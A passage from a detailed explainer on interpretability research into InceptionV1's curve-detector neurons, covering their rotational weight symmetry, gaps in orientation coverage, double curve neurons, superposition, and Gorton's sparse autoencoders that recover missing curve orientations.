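In words, rotating the preferred orientations of both neurons also rotates the pattern of weights between them.

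This symmetry carries equivariance from one layer to the next. If the earlier layer is equivariant, T(a) has the same activation at Rp on the rotated image as a has at p on the original. The weights for those two activations are also equal, so every product in the sum for T(b) matches a product in the sum for b. If T(b) and b also have the same bias, T(b) responds to the rotated image exactly as b responds to the original.

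Olah and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with four curve orientations, 90 degrees apart, in each of two successive layers, which gives 16 grids of weights. If the symmetry were exact, four grids, one for each difference in orientation between the earlier and later neurons, would be enough to reconstruct all 16. The weights excite along the arc when the orientations are equal and inhibit when they are opposite, and both patterns rotate from neuron to neuron. Much of what we learn about one curve neuron therefore applies to the others.

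They chose these four orientations because the weights were clean and the spacing was even, so the example shows the symmetry at its best. Quarter turns are also the easiest case for a square grid. A 90-degree rotation maps a 5×5 grid onto itself, but a 36-degree rotation moves most points to places between grid positions, so a network can only approximate the rotated pattern. Olah and colleagues also note that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing, and that one neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest, or a small exception of its own. A researcher who studied one member and assumed the others matched could miss these differences.

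High-low frequency detectors have the same kind of symmetry but a simpler construction. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred detail on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an unfocused background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen of them in mixed3a. They factorised the weights from conv2d2 into two groups of input neurons and tested each group on drawn patterns. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. All the detectors use the same two groups, but the spatial arrangement of the weights differs. One detector might have positive weights for high frequencies on its left and for low frequencies on its right, while another has the reverse.

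In that circuit, only the spatial pattern of the weights has to rotate, because the inputs have no orientation. In the curve circuit, the inputs have to change too. Earlier arch neurons excite later arch neurons, and earlier bowl neurons excite later bowl neurons. A gap or irregularity among the curves in one layer could therefore affect the curves in the next, whereas a high-low frequency detector can take any orientation as long as its two kinds of input exist.

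### Curve neurons built by hand

If this account of the weights is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* credits Chris Olah with the first version of such a network and Nick Cammarata with expanding it for the article. In his conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) calls it a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. The network had about 50,000 parameters and hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. A small Python program set the weights without any training, following the group's understanding of how edges become lines and lines become curves.

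The artificial neurons match the natural ones on drawn curves, which is good evidence that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. A researcher working from weight diagrams could give a plausible explanation that leaves out an essential step, but a network built from that explanation would probably not work.

The test is weaker evidence about what else InceptionV1's neurons do. The artificial neurons lacked the natural ones' robustness to colour and texture, so the natural weights must have some effect that the hand-set ones don't reproduce. The many small weights that nobody has explained may account for part of it. Comparing responses to drawn curves also can't reveal whether some other kind of stimulus excites only the natural neurons, so the test leaves open whether they respond only to curves, a question the hand-labelled photographs had not settled either.

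A stricter test would replace the natural neurons with the artificial ones and measure how well InceptionV1 still classifies photographs. In the same talk, Olah reports a simpler intervention on another circuit. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing animal heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Such an edit tests whether the rest of the network uses a neuron as its description implies, which the match on drawn curves can't show.

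### Curve neurons in other networks

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that they had found curve neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV1. They had also seen some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

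They called this evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet spent enough time comparing networks to give a confident answer. A rigorous comparison would first have to show that the neurons in different networks detect the same feature, not two features that merely occur together, and then find the same pattern of weights behind them. The four networks were also similar, all convolutional and designed between 2012 and 2016, and most of this work used networks trained on ImageNet. The results from Places365 help somewhat, but photographs of places also contain many curves.

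In early 2021, Schubert and colleagues reported high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also factorised the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and each time recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency group. This is evidence that the circuit recurs across networks along with the neurons.

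Olah and colleagues built rotation into a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. Half of its neurons came in 16 rotated copies with tied weights, and the other half had to respond identically to every rotation. The researchers did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor. But in the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's families of rotated neurons, including curve detectors.

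Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction. The rotated copies alone don't confirm it, since the design guaranteed them, but the design didn't specify that any of the copied neurons would detect curves. Because the design spaces the copies 22.5 degrees apart, a curve family in that network can't have the kind of large gap that appears in the radial tuning curves of InceptionV1's mixed3b.

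## The missing orientations and the double curve neurons

The radial tuning curve for mixed3b has ten unevenly spaced petals, one for each curve neuron. There are two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so no neuron is dedicated to curves that face in those directions. But the OpenAI group claimed in the same article that the family spans all orientations, and Olah and colleagues wrote that the neurons "tile the full 360 degrees of potential orientations".

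### How a family can span all orientations and still have gaps

Both statements can be true because each neuron responds to a wide range of orientations. "Span" could mean that every orientation excites at least one neuron a little, or that every orientation excites at least one strongly, and a gap in the plot contradicts only the stronger meaning.

In a simple model, a neuron's response to a curve d degrees from its preferred orientation is cos(2d) for d up to 45 degrees, and zero beyond that. This roughly matches the bell shape and cutoff that the group saw when they rotated photographs. If two neighbouring neurons prefer orientations g degrees apart, a curve halfway between them is g/2 degrees from each, so each responds with strength cos(g).

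| Distance between neighbours | Response of each neuron halfway between them |
|---|---|
| 36 degrees (ten evenly spaced neurons) | 0.81 |
| 60 degrees | 0.50 |
| 80 degrees | 0.17 |
| 90 degrees or more | 0 |

In this model, the ten neurons span all orientations in the weak sense as long as neighbours are less than 90 degrees apart. With a gap of 80 degrees, they would still meet that definition, but a curve in the middle of the gap would produce only about a sixth of the response that a well-aligned curve does.

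The plot may also make the coverage look better than it is. If each point shows the strongest response over all radii, the tightest curves probably determine the edges of the petals, and the gaps are wider for nearly straight curves.

The rotated photographs show that something responds at each angle, but not that the response is equally good at every angle. They therefore support only the weak sense of "span", and "tile" seems a little too strong.

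### What the group knew about double curve neurons

The group said one factor behind the gaps was that mixed3b also contains double curve neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

Two other kinds of neuron resemble double curve neurons. Curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond to curves at two orientations, but their second response is weak and is to the opposite orientation. Neurons for S-shapes, spirals and circles also use curves in several orientations, but they detect a particular arrangement of those curves, whereas a double curve neuron responds to either of its two curves alone.

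Double curves are one of the families in the group's taxonomy of the first five layers. The researchers made the taxonomy by hand, using visualisations, dataset examples and weights, and described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but regarded many others as categories of convenience or had low confidence in them. They wrote whole articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others. The ten curve neurons are among the well-studied ones, so we have much more evidence for the label "curve" than for "double curve". Many neurons in mixed3b didn't fit any neat category, often because they were too complex to describe as simple shapes but not yet specific to an object.

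*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. Ten of these are curve neurons, and the other 20 include circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as double curves, so there must be fewer than 20 double curve neurons.

All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has only a fifth of the layer's neurons. Voss, Goh and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. Larger filters can't fully explain this, because the 5×5 branch of mixed3a specialises in colour and contains no curve neurons. They suggest that specialisation reinforces itself during training, as the first half of a branch learns features that are useful to the second half and the second half comes to rely on them.

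The double curve neurons therefore cover the same window of the image as the curve neurons and receive their input through the same 32 bottleneck channels. This makes it plausible that the two kinds of neuron work together, but doesn't prove it. A double curve neuron can't fill a gap in the orientations alone, because its activation doesn't let later layers distinguish which of its two curves is present.

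Gorton considers it very natural to suspect that double curve neurons are an example of superposition, and later found that one of them, mixed3b/n/359, splits mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double one. But double curve neurons could also respond to two orientations because later layers don't need to distinguish them. InceptionV1 has other neurons that respond to either of two patterns for this reason, such as the neurons in conv2d1 that respond to an edge whichever side is darker. If this is why double curve neurons do so, later neurons should treat the two orientations alike, whereas superposition is useful only if later neurons can separate them.

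### Three explanations for a gap

**The network represents the orientation poorly.** Nothing in InceptionV1's training rewards covering all orientations evenly. Most photographs are taken upright, so curves facing some directions may help less with classification than others. If this explanation is right, no combination of neurons in the layer would respond strongly and selectively to curves in the gap. The network would also be worse at distinguishing two orientations inside the gap than outside it, and circle detectors in later layers would get little input from the part of the circle with the missing orientation.

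Two neighbouring neurons can together indicate a curve's orientation precisely, even when each responds weakly. If two neurons in the model above are 60 degrees apart, a curve halfway between them produces a response of 0.5 in each, while a curve 20 degrees from one and 40 degrees from the other produces 0.77 in the nearer neuron and 0.17 in the other. If a fainter curve halves both responses, their ratio stays the same, so the ratio indicates the curve's orientation and the size of the responses indicates its strength.

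Fel and colleagues say the neurons cover orientation coarsely. If orientation is a continuous property that ten neurons sample, it isn't surprising that some angles fall between the samples.

Neighbours can even produce a selective detector for the missing orientation. If there is another curve neuron 25 degrees further out on each side, a later neuron can add the two inner responses and subtract the two outer ones. In the middle of the gap, the outer neurons are silent and the result is 1. At the preferred orientation of an inner neuron, the result is only 1 − cos(50°) = 0.36. Without the subtraction, it would be 1 there too, so the detector would not be selective.

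Joint coverage predicts that such a detector would use only ordinary curve neurons. It cannot work if the neighbours are 90 degrees or more apart, because neither fires in the middle of the gap, so there is no activity to combine.

**A combination that includes polysemantic neurons represents the orientation.** On this explanation, some neuron responds strongly to both the missing orientation and something else, and the activity of other neurons distinguishes the two. Double curve neurons are the obvious candidates, though some uncategorised neurons might also contribute. If so, a detector for the missing orientation would give a large weight to at least one polysemantic neuron and would stop working if a researcher silenced that neuron. This mechanism could work in a gap of any width, since it doesn't depend on how the neighbours respond there.

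Each of the three explanations could apply to a different gap. For example, joint coverage is more likely to explain the smaller gaps at the bottom of the plot than the large ones at the top.

### How two neurons can represent a missing orientation

The explanation involving polysemantic neurons is the least intuitive of the three, but an example with two neurons shows how it works. Suppose neuron S fires for curves at 180 degrees, and neuron D, a double curve neuron, fires for curves at either 60 or 180 degrees. No neuron fires only for curves at 60 degrees.

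A 180-degree curve gives (S, D) = (1, 1), and a 60-degree curve gives (0, 1). D is active in both cases, but S is active only in the first. A neuron in the next layer can therefore detect 60 degrees by computing

ReLU(D − S),

which needs only a weight of +1 from D and a weight of −1 from S. S itself gives the strength of the 180-degree curve.

| Curves at the position | S | D | ReLU(D − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
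| 60 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 180 degrees, faint | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both, and the responses add up | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both, but D responds as if to one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, and the 60-degree curve silences S | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last three rows show what can happen when both curves appear at one position. If D adds its responses to the two curves, its value is 2 and both readings are correct. If D can't rise above 1, the vector is the same as for a 180-degree curve alone, so the 60-degree curve goes undetected.

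The last row may be the most realistic of the three, because opposing curves suppressed 3b:379 in the tests on photographs and these two curves are 120 degrees apart. If the 60-degree curve suppresses S completely, the next layer does not detect the 180-degree curve and computes twice the correct strength for the 60-degree curve. Weaker suppression would cause a smaller error of the same kind.

Even with a single curve, the subtraction works only if S and D respond to curves near 180 degrees in the same way. If D's second preferred orientation were 190 degrees instead of 180, then in the cosine model a curve at 225 degrees would produce no response in S but a response of 0.34 in D, and the subtraction would falsely indicate a weak curve at 60 degrees. Subtracting another curve neuron that prefers an orientation near 225 degrees would correct this error, so a combination that works well in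 the real network would probably involve several neurons.

### When the example becomes superposition

In this example, D is polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the two neurons represent only two features. People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* was a response to two conversations in which people had assumed they were the same.

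The example becomes superposition if S is also a double curve neuron and responds to 300 degrees as well as 180. The two neurons then represent three orientations:

- A curve at 60 degrees gives (S, D) = (0, 1).
- A curve at 180 degrees gives (1, 1).
- A curve at 300 degrees gives (1, 0).

If only one curve is present, the next layers can recover all three orientations at any strength. ReLU(D − S) detects 60 degrees, ReLU(S − D) detects 300 degrees, and the smaller of S and D gives the strength of a 180-degree curve. A network can compute the smaller value as D − ReLU(D − S), though this takes one more step.

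But if curves at 60 and 300 degrees appear together and their responses add up, the result is (1, 1), the same as for one curve at 180 degrees. No later computation on these two neurons can distinguish the two cases. The arrangement is useful only if the two curves rarely appear at the same position.

This is true of curves most of the time, but photographs contain many small circles, such as eyes and wheels, and each circle contains both curves. The branch's neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes might help later layers recognise these cases.

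### What would tell the explanations apart

Finding a combination of neurons that responds strongly and selectively to a missing orientation would be good evidence that the layer doesn't represent it poorly. It wouldn't show whether the combination depends on polysemantic neurons, since neighbouring curve neurons can also produce such a response. A researcher would have to check which neurons contribute, or silence the double curve neurons and test the combination again on the same drawn curves. If it still responds strongly and selectively, the neighbouring curve neurons are probably enough to produce the response.

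Neither test shows that InceptionV1 uses the combination. Researchers can often extract information from a layer even when later layers don't use it. To show that the network does, one would first have to find neurons in mixed4a whose weights separate the two orientations of a double curve neuron, for example with a positive weight from D and a negative weight from S. One would then have to change the combination's activity and check whether those neurons respond as expected.

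## Sparse autoencoders recover missing curve orientations

Gorton searched for the missing orientations in combinations of neurons using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method other researchers had already used to extract interpretable features from language models. The SAE is trained only on the network's activity on photographs, with no information about curves, and the researcher checks afterwards whether any of the features it learned respond to curves. Fitting a weighted sum of neurons to drawings of curves at a missing orientation would be weaker evidence, because the 5×5 branch has 96 neurons and such a fit might succeed even if the network never uses that orientation.

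### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector as its input and tries to produce the same vector as its output. It has to build the output by adding up directions from a list that it learns, called a dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of dictionary feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for this input, and b is a constant vector. For the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, x, b and every dᵢ have 96 entries, one for each neuron.

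The part of the SAE that computes the strengths is the encoder. Each strength is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of 96 weights and cᵢ is a bias. The ReLU prevents negative strengths, so a feature is either present to some degree or absent. The part that adds up the directions is the decoder.

The earlier example with two neurons shows why the encoder and decoder need separate weights. Neuron S fires for curves at 180 degrees, and neuron D fires for curves at 60 or 180 degrees. A 60-degree curve adds (0, 1) to the activation vector (S, D), so the feature's direction in the decoder should be (0, 1). But to detect the curve, the encoder has to compute ReLU(D − S), which uses the weights (−1, 1).

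Gorton adopted parts of a training recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as the average over all activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖,

where x̂ is the SAE's output and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of the features, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts.

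If the penalty ignored the lengths of the directions, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. Anthropic's researchers had previously prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. In the new recipe they let the lengths vary and penalised the product of strength and length, and they believed this was the most important of their changes.

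### Why the penalty favours few active features

Suppose a dictionary for the two neurons contains three directions of length 1. One is S alone, one is D alone, and one is both neurons equally, (1, 1)/√2. A curve at 180 degrees produces the vector (1, 1), and the SAE can rebuild it exactly in many ways. Three of them are:

| Features used | Strengths (S alone, D alone, both) | Sum of strengths | Sum of squared strengths |
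|---|---|---|---|
| The two single neurons | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The shared direction | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| All three | 0.5, 0.5, 0.71 | 1.71 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when only the shared direction is active. A penalty on the squared strengths would instead be lowest in the last row, where every feature is slightly active. The example also shows how an SAE can learn directions that differ from those of individual neurons. S and D always fire together for a 180-degree curve, so using one direction for the pair gives a lower L1 penalty than using two separate ones.

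The penalty also switches weak features off completely. If a single direction of length 1 fits x exactly with strength s, the SAE minimises (s − f)² + λf, and the best value is

f = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise.

A penalty on the square of f would give f = s/(1 + λ), which is zero only when s is zero. However, the L1 penalty also makes the features that remain active too weak, by λ/2 in this case.

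A larger λ therefore leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. In Anthropic's tests on a one-layer language model, with a dictionary of 131,072 features, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from about 100 to 39 to 20. The normalised squared error rose from 0.03 to 0.07 to 0.13.

### Training on InceptionV1

Gorton trained one SAE for each of the five early layers, using ImageNet photographs. To save computation, Gorton trained the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one branch each. The dictionary sizes in the table are Gorton's expansion factors multiplied by the number of neurons Szegedy and colleagues list for each layer or branch.

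| Layer | Neurons covered | L1 coefficient λ | Expansion factor | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 768 |

The curve result comes from the last row. The 768 features are an upper limit, since some may rarely or never activate, and Gorton doesn't say how many were active.

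Gorton sampled activation vectors from each photograph at ten of the 784 positions in mixed3b. Most positions produce only small activations, for example because they show background, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activation. The SAE processed 5 billion activation vectors during training. Ten positions from each of about 1.2 million photographs make about 12 million vectors, so the SAE went through the data several hundred times.

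This sampling suits a search for curve features, because clear curves are rare and strongly activate the neurons that detect them. It also means the SAE was trained less on faint curves, which cause most of the curve neurons' firings.

The penalty coefficient λ of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ isn't comparable to Anthropic's recommended default of 5. If all activations were ten times larger, the squared error would grow by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10, so λ would have to be ten times larger to keep the same balance. Anthropic rescales its activations to a standard size before training, and its default applies only to activations of that size. Gorton doesn't state the scale, so we can't infer from the coefficient alone how many features were typically active at once.

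### Correcting the copy of the network

Gorton used a copy of InceptionV1 from Lucent, a software library that had converted the network from its original framework, TensorFlow, to PyTorch. The copy behaved differently from the network that the OpenAI group had studied.

The fault was in two local response normalisation layers, which reduce a neuron's activation when neurons in nearby channels are also active at the same position. In the original network, the second of these layers comes directly after conv2d2 and replaces each activation a with

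a / √(2 + α Σ a²),

where α is 0.0001 and the sum runs over the nearby channels. Under the username liv0617 (2024), in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*, Gorton explained that Lucent had the wrong values for α and for the constant that should be 2. A further trap is that PyTorch divides α by the number of channels in the sum, which is 10 here, before using it. A correct copy therefore needs an α of 0.001.

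A wrong α can change the layer's output considerably. Suppose the squares add up to 100,000. The original layer divides the activation by √12, or about 3.5. With an α ten times too small, it would divide by √3, or about 1.7, and the output would be twice as large. If the squares add up to only 1,000, the output would be about 2% larger. The error would therefore exaggerate strong responses relative to weak ones, and mixed3b would receive distorted inputs.

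Gorton confirmed the correction by repeating the OpenAI group's tests of curve neurons on drawn curves. The corrected copy reproduced the 2020 plots, while the faulty one produced very different plots. Without the correction, Gorton would have compared the dictionary features with neurons that behaved differently from those the OpenAI group had described. Anyone who repeats the work with an uncorrected copy of Lucent could have the same problem.

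### The test on drawn curves

For the main test, Gorton showed the network drawn curves of various orientations and radii, like those Cammarata and colleagues had used, and recorded the responses of the neurons and the dictionary features. One figure shows the features' heatmaps beside the neurons', with an empty space wherever a feature has no matching neuron. It also shows radial tuning curves for both.

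Some of the features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that had no curve neuron, and Gorton reports that they fill several of the gaps. Gorton doesn't give the angles of the new features in the text or caption, or say there whether they close both of the large gaps at the top of the 2020 plot, and the figure shows only a subset of the new features. It is safest to conclude only that the SAE found curve features in some of the gaps.

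The matches with known neurons are a useful check on the method. If the SAE had failed to recover the best-understood neurons in the layer, there would be little reason to trust the features it found between them. Features that peak at one orientation of a drawn curve are further evidence, because the SAE was not optimised to produce them. It was trained to reconstruct activity on photographs, while the test used drawings of isolated curves at evenly varied angles.

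The test mainly supports two of the four claims Cammarata and colleagues made about curve neurons. It shows that the features respond over a range of radii, which is part of generality, and that they extend the family to more orientations. It provides much less evidence of purity, because any of the new features might also respond to something the drawings don't contain, and Gorton reports no hand-labelling of photographs like that done for 3b:379.

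### Standard deviations and the length of a petal

Gorton followed the 2020 article in measuring responses in standard deviations. This works well for comparing ten similar neurons, but less well for comparing neurons with dictionary features, because a unit that fires rarely has a small standard deviation.

Suppose that when a unit fires, its activation follows an exponential distribution, as is roughly true for 3b:379. An activation of five times its average firing strength is then about 11 standard deviations above its mean over all cases if the unit fires in 11% of them, and about 35 if it fires in 1%. The L1 penalty favors features that fire rarely, so their petals may be longer than those of the neurons for this reason alone.

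This doesn't affect a petal's direction or angular width, so a feature that peaks in a gap does prefer an orientation in that gap. But a long petal doesn't show that the network represents that orientation as strongly as other orientations. A feature built from the weak responses of the neurons on either side of a wide gap could still have a long petal if it rarely fires.

### Which neurons fill the gaps

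The new features could draw on overlapping curve neurons, on polysemantic neurons such as double curve neurons, or on both. The SAE's sparsity penalty favours features between two curve neurons even if no other neuron takes part. For example, if two neighbouring neurons prefer orientations 60 degrees apart, a curve halfway between them produces a response of 0.5 in each under the cosine model. Rebuilding this activity from one feature per neuron takes two strengths of 0.5, which add up to 1. A single feature that points equally along both neurons can rebuild it with a strength of 0.71, which lowers the penalty by 29%. The reduction is the same for any two neurons whose preferred orientations are less than 90 degrees apart. The encoder can keep such a feature selective by subtracting the responses of the next curve neurons on either side.

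The SAE also has enough features, 768, to cover the missing orientations. The ten curve neurons are about a tenth of the neurons in the 5×5 branch. If the same share of the SAE's features represented curves, it would have 80 curve features, or one every 4.5 degrees. This figure is only an illustration, but the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, probably affects how completely its features cover the orientations. A larger dictionary could produce more curve features without any change in the network.

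The direction dᵢ of each new feature gives each neuron's contribution, so it could show whether the feature relies mainly on neighbouring curve neurons or on double curve neurons. Gorton doesn't list these contributions for the features that fill the gaps. The nearest evidence is that two single-curve features give a large weight to the double curve neuron mixed3b/n/359. Polysemantic neurons therefore help represent some curves, but Gorton doesn't say whether either feature lies in a gap.

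### What remains unreported

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples. They seemed to Gorton to reflect a more general trend, but Gorton doesn't try to defend this systematically. The paper also omits several numbers, which makes it hard to judge the extent of the curve result.

Gorton's paper doesn't report the total number of curve features or their angles, so we can't tell how many gaps remain or whether several features share nearly the same orientation. In a later paper, Gorton describes the result as "many additional curve detectors" but again gives no count.

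The reconstruction error is also missing. If the SAE rebuilt the activation vectors poorly, the part it left out could contain other information about curves, such as weak responses that the penalty had removed. But a low error wouldn't prove that the features are the right ones. Anthropic's researchers found that an SAE's loss is an imperfect measure of how useful its features are, and recommended inspecting the features as well.

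Gorton also does not report repeat runs of the same SAE from different starting points. In the Anthropic recipe, the directions start out random, so two runs can end with different dictionaries. If the gap features appeared at similar orientations in each run, that would suggest the activity favours those orientations. If their orientations differed between runs, the activity would more likely vary smoothly across the gap, and each run would divide it differently. Gorton trained two more SAEs on the branch, using larger penalties, but used them to study the double curve neuron.

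Gorton didn't test how changing the new features' activity affects the rest of the network. The same issue of *Circuits Updates* describes a suitable experiment, which Jack Lindsey ran on a four-layer language model. He set a feature's strength to zero or doubled it, passed the altered activity to the later layers, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. He then compared this with the effect of other changes to the activity. The preliminary results suggested that the model responded to feature directions significantly more than expected by chance.

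A researcher could subtract a gap feature's contribution, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, from the output of the 5×5 branch wherever the feature is active, and check whether circle detectors in mixed4a respond less to circles. A clear drop, larger than the drop from subtracting a random vector of the same size, would be evidence that later neurons use the recovered orientation.

### Later dictionaries

Within months, Gorton (2024) repeated part of the work in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, using the earlier method to train an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b. This again produced curve features with meaningful structure among them, so they don't depend on restricting the SAE to one branch. However, both results come from the same researcher using the same method.

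The main subject of that paper was a related model, the group crosscoder. It takes the activation vector from one position in an image and is trained to predict the vectors at the matching position in 32 versions of the image: 16 rotations, including the original, and their mirror images. In this model, a curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as real curve and line features should, since a line looks the same upside down. But the training data contained every photograph at 16 angles, so the result doesn't show which orientations an SAE would find from upright photographs.

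Fel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication by a wider group. They report that both the neurons and the SAE features of InceptionV1 divide curve orientation into separate petals, which they regard as fragments of one continuous representation. This supports the finding that SAE features cover curve orientations, but they focus on how the fragments fit together and do not address which of the gaps from 2020 the features fill.

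*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studies other layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and cites the recovered curve detectors without testing them again. It uses a newer SAE design that keeps only the strongest features for each input, here 32, and sets the rest to zero. This controls the number of active features directly, so it needs no L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Anthropic found that this design gave a significantly better balance between sparsity and reconstruction error than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Repeating Gorton's curve test with this design would help show whether the gap features depend on the penalty.

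A repeat could also correct for natural photographs containing some orientations more often than others. *IRIS* (2026), which studies orientation in vision transformers using SAEs with the same basic design as Gorton's, does this by rotating every training image by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees. An SAE trained on upright photographs may devote more features to common orientations and cover rare ones poorly. For curves, the rotations would have to cover the full 360 degrees, because half a turn changes an arch into a bowl.

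Some researchers have released their dictionaries. For example, *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders* offers eight, each with 65,536 features, but they are for a vision transformer. No comparable release seems to exist for mixed3b, so anyone who wants to find the angles of the recovered curve features or trace the neurons behind them would probably have to train a new SAE.

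## Other recovered features, split neurons and branches

Gorton also found dictionary features unrelated to gaps in the curve family, including some that respond to brightness or to boundaries between objects, and others that respond to the separate curves that one double curve neuron combines. Many neurons in the early layers had no clear description, and these examples suggest that at least some of them are mixtures of simpler features.

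### Brightness gradients and boundaries

Gorton presents one feature from each of the five early layers, alongside the most similar neuron. To see how each feature behaves below its maximum, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest recorded activation into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from each. All five features were fairly easy to interpret over the whole range. This is a better check than looking only at the top images, but weaker than the hand-labelling of 3b:379, because Gorton chose which features to show and nobody labelled the photographs without seeing the activations. We also can't tell from five examples what share of each dictionary is this clear.

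The example from the second layer, conv2d1/f/196, responds to brightness gradients, where the image gets steadily lighter in one direction. Its main neuron is conv2d1/n/44, which the OpenAI group could not place in any family. The SAE divides this neuron's activity among features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts, and edges with either side darker.

This makes n/44 polysemantic, but it doesn't show that conv2d1 is in superposition, because the layer's features could still be at right angles to one another. Gorton's dictionary has room for 256 features in this layer of 64 neurons, but Gorton chose that number. The number of features that activate and the angles between them would be better evidence, but the paper gives neither.

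The mixed3b example involves more closely related features. Neuron mixed3b/n/376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a generic boundary feature, mixed3b/f/95, and a feature for fur boundaries in the same orientation.

f/95 may be less generic than it looks. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) discusses a known fault of SAEs called absorption, in which a specific feature stops a more general one from firing. For example, an SAE trained on a language model might learn a feature for cities in the USA that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, because those cities have features of their own. Absorption requires that the specific feature occurs only together with the general one, which holds here because every fur boundary is also a boundary.

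The L1 penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a plain boundary adds a vector of length 1 to the layer's activity, and fur adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Rebuilding a fur boundary from a generic feature and a separate fur feature takes strengths of 1 and 0.5, which total 1.5. A single feature pointing along the combined vector needs a strength of only 1.12, so the penalty is lower if the generic feature doesn't activate on fur boundaries. Gorton doesn't report how strongly f/95 responds to fur boundaries, which would show whether this has happened.

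### A double curve neuron in three parts

Gorton's most striking example of a split neuron is the double curve neuron mixed3b/n/359. Of the three dictionary features with the largest weights on this neuron, one responds to left curves, one responds to right curves, and one still responds to both.

Since n/359 alone can't distinguish its two curves, the two single-curve features show that other neurons in the branch respond differently to each curve. These features don't show that later layers use the difference.

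Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the SAE. To test this, Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher L1 coefficients and compared the maximum activations of the matching features in each. As the coefficient increased, the double feature's maximum fell, while the maxima of the left and right features rose. This fits the suspicion, since a sparser dictionary seems to move the double feature's activity to the two single-curve features.

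The fall alone is weak evidence, because the L1 penalty shrinks the strength of every active feature. But the single-curve features rose, and shrinkage alone should have lowered them too, so the SAEs with a larger penalty probably learned to represent the same curves differently.

However, the penalty could cause this change whether or not the network treats the two curves as separate features. Suppose a left curve activates n/359 and a second neuron equally, and a right curve activates n/359 and a third neuron equally. An SAE can reconstruct the activations for both curves exactly with either one feature per neuron or one per curve.

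| | One feature per neuron | One feature per curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest strength of the double feature | 1 | none needed |
| Highest strength of each single-curve feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of strengths for one curve | 2 | 1.41 |

Moving from the first dictionary to the second reproduces the trend Gorton observed. The second dictionary lowers the sum of strengths by 0.59 for every curve. The loss multiplies this reduction by λ, so a larger λ favors the second dictionary more, even if that dictionary rebuilds some other images slightly less well.

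This calculation does not depend on the next layer, mixed4a. Even if every neuron there treated the two curves alike, so that the feature the network used was "a curve facing either way", the penalty would still favour splitting it.

### Experiments where the true features are known

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with only one dictionary feature on artificial data generated from two features at right angles that tended to occur together. The dictionary feature mixed the two when the L1 penalty coefficient was 0.001, but matched one of them cleanly when it was 0.1. This supports Gorton's interpretation by showing that a larger penalty can remove a false mixture.

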